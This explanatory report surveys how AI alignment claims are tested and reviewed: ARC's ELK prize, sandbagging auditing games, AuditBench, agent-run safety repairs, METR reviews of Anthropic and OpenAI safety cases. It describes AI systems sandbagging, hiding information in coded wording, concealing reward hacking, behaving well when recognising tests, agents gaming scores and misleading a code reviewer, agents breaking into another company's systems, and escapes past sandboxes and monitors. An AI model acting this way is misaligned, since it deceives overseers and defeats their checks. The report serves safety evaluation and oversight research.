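Judges have less to argue about when somebody already knows the right answer or can measure it. They only have to decide whether a plan survives a particular objection, whether auditors found a planted flaw, or how much a method reduced some bad behaviour, without having to predict whether a plan would make a future system safe. Experts can still disagree about whether the result matters for more capable systems.

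### The diamond in the vault

One narrower problem is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which came up in the discussion of Riggs's post. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains it with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The report sets out the approach of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research organisation.

An AI operates the vault. One part of it, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to rely on the video.

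Suppose one sequence of actions would let a thief take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may choose those actions because the predicted video looks fine. But the predictor could hardly get that video right without representing the screen internally. ELK is the problem of extracting that information. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors wanted a method that would still work if the AI found plans that fooled every sensor.

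"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes training a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The difficulty is making the reporter answer honestly when its trainers can't tell whether an answer is right.

### A builder and a breaker

Christiano and colleagues test ideas for ELK with a game. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which the training might fail. The builder says what an honest reporter would do there, and the breaker describes a dishonest one that the same training could produce. The builder can then argue that the situation is impossible or that training would favour the honest reporter. If this argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another situation; otherwise, the builder needs a new proposal.

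The simplest proposal is to train the reporter on easy cases. In these cases, a weak AI runs the vault, so people can always tell what happened and label each case correctly. The builder hopes the reporter will also be honest about harder cases.

The breaker replies that two different reporters would give the same answers in training. One translates what the predictor has computed into terms people understand. The other answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The table shows how each would answer if asked whether the diamond was still there.

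| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter | Reporter that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases are all like the first two rows, so training on them gives no reason to prefer the honest reporter. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 cases, training would even favour a perfect imitator of those people, because its answers would match every label while the honest reporter's would differ from 50.

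Christiano and colleagues continued the game for several more rounds. The builder could, for example, let AI assistants improve people's understanding before they label the cases. Christiano and colleagues assume that debate and iterated amplification, two ways of training such assistants, work as well as their supporters hope. The breaker answers that the predictor may still learn things that people and their assistants couldn't discover with a similar amount of computing power. Christiano was therefore arguing that iterated amplification, his own earlier plan, would not solve this problem even if it worked.

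The rules also accept a counterexample from the breaker only if the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. A wrong answer about the diamond wouldn't count, for instance, if the predictor itself failed to detect the theft. This restriction spares judges many arguments about borderline cases.

It also puts the burden of proof on the builder, who loses if the breaker can describe one possible situation, however unlikely, where the proposal fails. The report's examples assume that the predictor reasons with a tidy network of probabilities, which Christiano and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They argue that it would be strange for a method to work on messy real systems but fail on this simple one. A judge who disagrees with that argument can accept every step of the counterexample and still think it irrelevant.

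### What the prize judges had to decide

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to outsiders in early 2022. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win $5,000 without solving ELK if it handled every counterexample ARC had already described, so that a breaker would need a new one. ARC would pay $50,000 for a strategy it hadn't considered if the strategy seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. If several people submitted the same idea, ARC could publish a counterexample to it, which later entries also had to handle.

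The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported $70,000 in awards to eight people, from 30 proposals by 25 entrants. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Nobody won $50,000, and ARC described a counterexample to each of the main prize-winning ideas.

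The judges still faced difficult decisions on this narrow question. Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, reasoning that true answers are useful. ARC pointed out that the reporter could instead pass the second AI information in code, by varying its wording without changing the meaning. ARC thought this trick would essentially always be available, so entries vulnerable to it earned only an honourable mention.

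Other entrants restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with one another. To break those entries, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide information in claims nobody could check, such as claims about events on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this an additional pessimistic assumption, so these entries won prizes. Whether an entry received $1,000 or at least $5,000 therefore depended on which assumptions the judges considered new.

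Another group of entries could be broken by a counterexample that had the same structure as a published one but wasn't technically identical. ARC called it "a little bit ambiguous" whether these entries deserved a prize, though most contained other ideas that were harder to break. ARC also admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest and no doubt made plenty of mistakes.

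ARC wrote the problem, attacked the entries and judged the results, so entrants had the same reason to be suspicious as in other contests run by a plan's critics. But ARC also published its main counterexamples, so a losing entrant could check them for mistakes. An unexplained vote would have been harder to dispute.

Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC was surprised by how similar the entries were. This could mean that there aren't many natural approaches, or that people who had all read the same report were thinking along the same lines.

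Breakers differ in skill, which can make this kind of contest unfair. Someone who proposed a builder-breaker tournament in a separate online discussion suggested that two builders should each face the same two breakers. Suppose two plans are equally flawed, and a strong breaker finds the flaw 80 percent of the time and a weak one 30 percent. If each plan faces a different breaker, the plan facing the strong one fails while the other survives 56 percent of the time. The reverse happens only 6 percent of the time. If both plans face both breakers, each has the same 14 percent chance of surviving. The judge then has to follow four discussions instead of two, and the builders shouldn't change their plans between discussions.

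In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would make significant progress towards solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) or understand clearly why it was hard. The Alignment Research Center later released a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. It described this formalization as an open problem central to its approach to ELK. Another research group, EleutherAI, also took up ELK in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

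### Building a tiered challenge

In 2022, a commenter on Riggs's post described bronze, silver and gold tests of increasing difficulty to replace a single target that looked impossible. The commenter gave no detailed rules, but people who run auditing games have since had to write some.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most carefully specified games. Sandbagging is when a model hides what it can do, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous system because it did badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A red team of three or four people trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and a blue team of similar size tried to work out which ones.

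The organisers of any such challenge first need proof that the planted flaw is real. Taylor and colleagues had the red team give each sandbagging model a password that restored its full ability. The password had to raise the model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. A referee could therefore confirm which models were sandbagging without relying on anyone's opinion.

The organisers also have to decide what the auditors can see and do. In the first phase of the main game, the blue team had up to 160 hours of work to question the models and examine their internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models on up to 16 worked examples from each test.

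Auditors who accused every model would find every flaw, so the scoring has to penalise false alarms. The red team made false alarms more likely by giving some harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. These models could not score more than five points below the model they came from. To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90 percent to every model that sandbagged and at most 50 percent to every model that didn't. Their evidence for each accusation also had to score at least 4 out of 7 for clarity, which left the referee some room for judgement.

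The table shows how organisers might turn these rules into three tiers. The tiers and numbers are invented.

| | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | Shows up in ordinary conversation | Shows up only in certain situations, and the model won't admit it | As for silver, and the planters have trained the model to defeat the auditors' known methods |
| What auditors can examine | The model, its internal activity and its training data | The model and its internal activity | The model and its internal activity |
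| Models | 10 flawed, 10 harmless | 30 flawed, 30 harmless | 100 flawed, 100 harmless |
| Flaws auditors must find | 8 | 27 | 100 |
| False alarms allowed | 2 | 3 | 5 |

An auditor who tossed a coin for each model would pass the bronze test only about 0.3 percent of the time. The gold test uses many more models because a perfect score on a few is weak evidence that an auditor rarely misses flaws. An auditor who misses 26 percent of flaws still has about a 5 percent chance of finding ten out of ten. An auditor with the same chance of finding 100 out of 100 would have to miss only about 3 percent.

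The people who intend to rely on the result could set the pass mark, provided they publish it before anyone sees the models. Neither team should set it, because the planters would want it high and the auditors would want it low. A developer who would use the method to approve a release needs a stricter mark than a funder looking for promising research.

### What auditors have found

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way people reward models and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams who investigated the model found the objective. The results were encouraging, but the organisers hadn't created harmless decoys to catch auditors who were too quick to accuse a model.

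The blue team in the sandbagging game did much worse. In the first phase, they judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three harmless models. They would have scored 50 percent if only the sandbaggers they found counted, compared with 20 percent when false alarms counted too. Taylor and colleagues think the team relied too much on prompting the models and reading their outputs, because the harmless models' strange habits looked suspicious. Detectors that read a model's internal activity did better on one sandbagger, but they also responded to double negatives.

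In the second phase, training on one correct worked example was enough to restore the full performance of every sandbagging model, and the blue team identified the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team still judged only two of the five correctly.

Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. AuditBench avoids this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor. It contains 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, including constant flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents about the model, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each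 set of tools and made ten guesses each time.

With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor found the planted behaviour in 35.5 percent of its attempts. This rose to 58 percent with the best tool, which used another model to write many different openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that didn't.

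The results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A method that does well at bronze could therefore be useless at silver. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that tests built around one kind of training may create false confidence.

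AuditBench also shows that a planted answer doesn't remove every judgement call. The auditor sometimes saw clear evidence that a model grew more excitable as a conversation went on, but reported that the model was flattering the user. Someone has to decide how close a guess must be to count as correct. The original model may also have had faults, so an auditor could report a real problem and be marked wrong because nobody had planted it. The auditor could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, so its success rate doesn't account for false alarms.

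### Measuring a repair

Another kind of test is to give researchers a problem to fix that existing benchmarks can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that they had given AI agents this task. They picked ten well-studied failures, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and following instructions hidden in a document. They regard ELK as too hard to supervise for this kind of study.

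For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and shared their scores. They couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked their code before each run.

The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

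share = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

If a model goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test, for example, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each failure had three to five such tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the shares by multiplying them and taking the appropriate root, so a poor result on one test lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. Shares of 90, 90 and 10 percent average 63 percent, but their combined score is 43 percent. A share of zero on any test makes the combined score zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

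The best methods closed 96 percent of the gap for reward hacking and 82 percent for deception, but only 26 percent for sycophancy. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Optimising for a single benchmark did not produce gains that carried over, which is a good reason not to base a tier on one test.

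Chen and colleagues had used the unseen test to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so it wasn't completely independent. They had not used Petri, an automated auditing tool, to choose anything. Petri rated the repaired models safer than the originals for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the combined safety score and passed the checks on other abilities.

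Chen and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that agents can produce large numbers of promising methods for people to refine, not as the outcome of a direct contest. The agents could learn from failed attempts, and their result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 5 points, the best score would typically be about 13 points too high, whereas the best of four would be about 5 points too high. The researchers also say that their volunteers may not represent the strongest people in the field.

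The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in some they tried to imitate the test or mislead the reviewer. None of these entries became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The organizers of a prize contest that relied on similar scores would have to expect more determined cheating from people or models with more to gain.

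### Agreeing about the result and not about safety

People can accept that a method passed one of these tests and still disagree about whether it makes a more capable system safe. Critics can also doubt that a solution to ELK is necessary. ARC says its counterexamples may or may not arise in practice. It wants a solution that works in the worst case because it fears a method good enough for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone had time to replace it. Someone who expects slower progress could reasonably prefer a method that works in all the likely cases but fails in a few strange ones.

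For auditing and repair, the more common doubt is whether passing the test is sufficient. A planted narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops by itself. Taylor and colleagues suspect that it is easier to restore a password-locked model's abilities than those of a model that has its own reasons for sandbagging. They also think a model that reasons about its plans could be either easier or harder to catch than theirs, so experts can't assume that the real problem is harder than the test. In the repair study, nobody checked whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. For failures that no benchmark covers, the agents also had nothing to optimise.

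The study includes an early attempt at a harder case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on this data closed 65 percent of the measured safety gap, while Anthropic's full alignment training for the released version closed 72 percent. But the audit covered only the same ten failures, so the two versions could differ in ways it didn't measure.

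Judges who agree on a test result can still end up disagreeing more about whether the method works. In a made-up case, two judges both give a method a 20 percent chance of working on much more capable systems, and both expect a method that works to pass the test 90 percent of the time. The first judge thinks a method that would fail on those systems has a 30 percent chance of passing, while the second thinks it has an 80 percent chance. If the method passes, the first judge's estimate that it works rises to 43 percent, and the second's rises only to 22 percent.

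The judges now know that they disagree about how often a method that will later fail can pass the test today. Researchers can study part of that question by making the test harder and seeing which methods still pass. AuditBench did this and found that the best tools lost nearly all their advantage on models with different training. Two judges arguing about whether those tools were ready to use would have learned something from that result, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

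Judges may disagree less after a failure. If the method in the example fails, their estimates fall to 3 and 11 percent, so both think it very unlikely to work. Someone who hoped to detect sandbagging by reading transcripts has to explain why that would work on a more capable model when it failed on a 70-billion-parameter one in a game with only five models.

Partial results can also be useful before anyone agrees about the larger question. Taylor and colleagues couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging, but they could restore the hidden abilities with a single example. A developer can do this without first deciding whether a model is hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend doing it routinely before testing for dangerous abilities, but they caution that it may not work on models that learned to sandbag in some other way.

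## Outside reviewers of AI developers' safety claims

AI developers have to decide whether to release a model long before experts agree on how to align much more capable ones. They ask the narrower question of whether this model is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders examine some of their answers.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by the testing organisation METR.

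### METR's review of the 2025 report

The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which people were already using. Anthropic considered nine ways a model might contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or deliberately doing poor safety research. It also made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable on complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

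METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the reviewers' access. Anthropic gave a small team the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 hadn't crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research, another group that had tested an early version of the model. The team also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test during training. METR published the list but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

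The reviewers tried to check those answers by interviewing employees who hadn't read them. By the time they published, they had done one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. They couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. They took many other statements on trust, so a developer that wanted to mislead them could probably have done so.

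METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, and accepted Anthropic's conclusion about each of the nine dangers. It objected mainly to the reasoning about hidden motives. Anthropic had argued that a model with a secret goal would have to work out how to conceal it without putting the plan into words, and that Opus 4 couldn't do this on complex tasks. METR replied that concealment might not be a complex task, because training could have made the model hide its motives out of habit, without reasoning about them.

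The same objection weakened the evidence from Anthropic's tests. If a model can recognise a test without explicitly thinking about it, it may be putting on good behaviour for the test even when researchers find nothing suspicious in its reasoning. Anthropic had also cited auditing games in which people and AI auditors found planted flaws. METR thought those flaws were so broad and easy to trigger that finding them was weak evidence that auditors would catch a subtle one.

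Another dispute concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its trainers mark its work. During training, Opus 4's cheating in code and its mentions of cheating in its reasoning fell at about the same rate. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model was really cheating less, because it expected a model learning to hide its cheating to stop mentioning it sooner. The reviewers didn't see why it would. They considered this one of the most concrete ways in which Opus 4 could have become misaligned and unexpectedly good at hiding it.

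These objections reduced the reviewers' confidence only slightly. They had experience with earlier models, and they thought Opus 4 was too limited to do much damage even if its motives were bad.

### What Anthropic changed

The review may have been most useful for correcting a factual claim. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for what it writes may learn to write reasoning that looks more innocent. When the reviewers asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

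After the reviewers asked Anthropic to summarise what it had blacked out, it also disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the final issues were new, so the difference between the two counts isn't the exact number fixed.

Anthropic chose the reviewer and, under a non-disclosure agreement, could check the review for confidential information before publication. METR says that Anthropic made no changes and that the review's conclusions and tone stayed the same. The public could therefore read the reviewers' objections, but the reviewers could not make Anthropic accept them, and Anthropic had already released both models.

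### The same conclusion for different reasons

Anthropic made regular reports of this kind part of its safety rules in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers how to select outside reviewers, when to involve them and what to let them see. But the commitment is loose. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi pointed out that Anthropic promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review.

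The next review, which began before the new rules took effect, covered a separate report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February. Anthropic then revised the report, so METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the original and one of the version it received on 3 March, with an appendix on how they differed. The reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers can compare the two reviews to see how a reviewer's opinion changed as the developer improved its case, which they couldn't do in 2025.

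In February, in its first Risk Report under the new rules, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating AI research. METR (2026) agreed in May, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's agreement also didn't extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

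The final verdicts show agreement in both 2025 and 2026, but the reviewers thought the published evidence was good enough only in 2025. This difference matters because a developer making a decision in February can't use what people learn by May. A reviewer who agrees because of what was learned later is reporting that things turned out well, and the argument the developer relied on may still be bad.

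Anthropic published another Risk Report in August. METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October and its section on automated research in November. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could also request an outside review of the whole report, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it hadn't done so. All the outside reviews described here came from one organisation, so they can't show whether a second reviewer would have reached the same verdict.

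METR has also assessed several developers together in a pilot. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes agreements that gave the companies no right to approve the industry-wide report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, but said it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### What a safety case asks of a reviewer

The Risk Reports resemble safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as release. The developer has to explain why a system is safe enough, so a critic doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous, but this doesn't settle how much proof the developer must provide.

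The reviewer has to judge each piece of evidence and then whether the pieces together support the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry most about the second step, since many sound studies can share one false assumption. Safeguards can also share a weakness. Suppose a training run has a 10 percent chance of producing a model that tries to escape, its sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs) fails 1 percent of the time, and the monitor misses 5 percent of escapes. If these are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 1 in 20,000. If a model that can escape the sandbox also fools the monitor half the time, the chance is 1 in 2,000. Two reviewers who accept all the test results but disagree about independence could therefore reach estimates that differ tenfold.

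In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines apply only to this stage of training, not to how people later use the model.

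In the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes how the review should work. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. OpenAI plans to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents, but 卜 mentions no similar plan for the dissent reports.

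This is a unanimity rule, and it makes more sense here than in a prize contest because a mistaken approval could let a dangerous model escape, while a mistaken veto delays a training run. But all the judges work for OpenAI and read the same documents, so they may make the same mistake. The dissent report should help if its author is free to be blunt. OpenAI reached a negative verdict without an outside panel when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites Astra as a model held back to allow more time to meet safety standards.

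Outsiders can also attack one part of a safety case and leave the overall verdict to others. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. A METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later did the same at OpenAI. The reviewers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. A vulnerability is much easier to agree about than an estimate of total risk because people can reproduce it, even if they argue about how serious it is.

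### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company.

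Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues. At the time, METR was the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers.

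thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes narrower projects, under agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

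The main differences are in what the reviewers can see and publish.

| Arrangement | What reviewers can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 review of Anthropic | Selected internal documents and answers to questions | The review, after Anthropic checks it for confidential information |
| Anthropic, lowest tier | What a narrow review requires | Results that Anthropic agrees to release |
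| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | Results, without Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Results, without approval; METR can publicly dispute any redactions |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can remove confidential details, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
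| OpenAI, Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests and safety-case documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

In each case the company selects the reviewers and still decides what to do with the model if they object. Anthropic compares its scheme to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison is somewhat generous, since a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't simply ignore the regulator they work for.

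thezvi welcomed the OpenAI projects but thought they fell well short of Altman's pledge, because none of the four groups would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objected that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

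Employees may also be nervous about talking. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising concerns. The researchers warned that the decision could discourage others from speaking openly. An outsider can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals are a problem for a reviewer who depends on candid staff.

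The reviewers depend on the companies too. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models. A company could withdraw that access after a harsh review. According to a report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

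### Verdicts on a model and on a method

None of these reviewers has certified that an alignment method will work on much more capable systems. METR's favourable verdict in 2025 relied heavily on what Opus 4 couldn't do. METR could doubt Anthropic's evidence about the model's motives and still call the risk low, because a model that struggles with long tasks is unlikely to carry out a complicated plot. That reasoning would no longer apply if the model became more capable, and the doubts about its motives would remain. METR accepted that the conclusion also applied to some later models, but only those within limits Anthropic had set out. It recommended harder tests for models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

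A safety case can also succeed even if nobody trusts the alignment method. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and security. Yudkowsky and Christiano could in principle both accept that a model is safe inside a good enough sandbox and still disagree about whether it would be safe outside one.

Apollo's work at OpenAI comes closer to testing alignment itself. Apollo will assess claims that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims concern particular models and records, so investigators can look for counterexamples. If they find none, they still need an argument that the next model will be similar.

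InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. For the first level, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. They also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, so proof that an alignment method works wouldn't satisfy them. They left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
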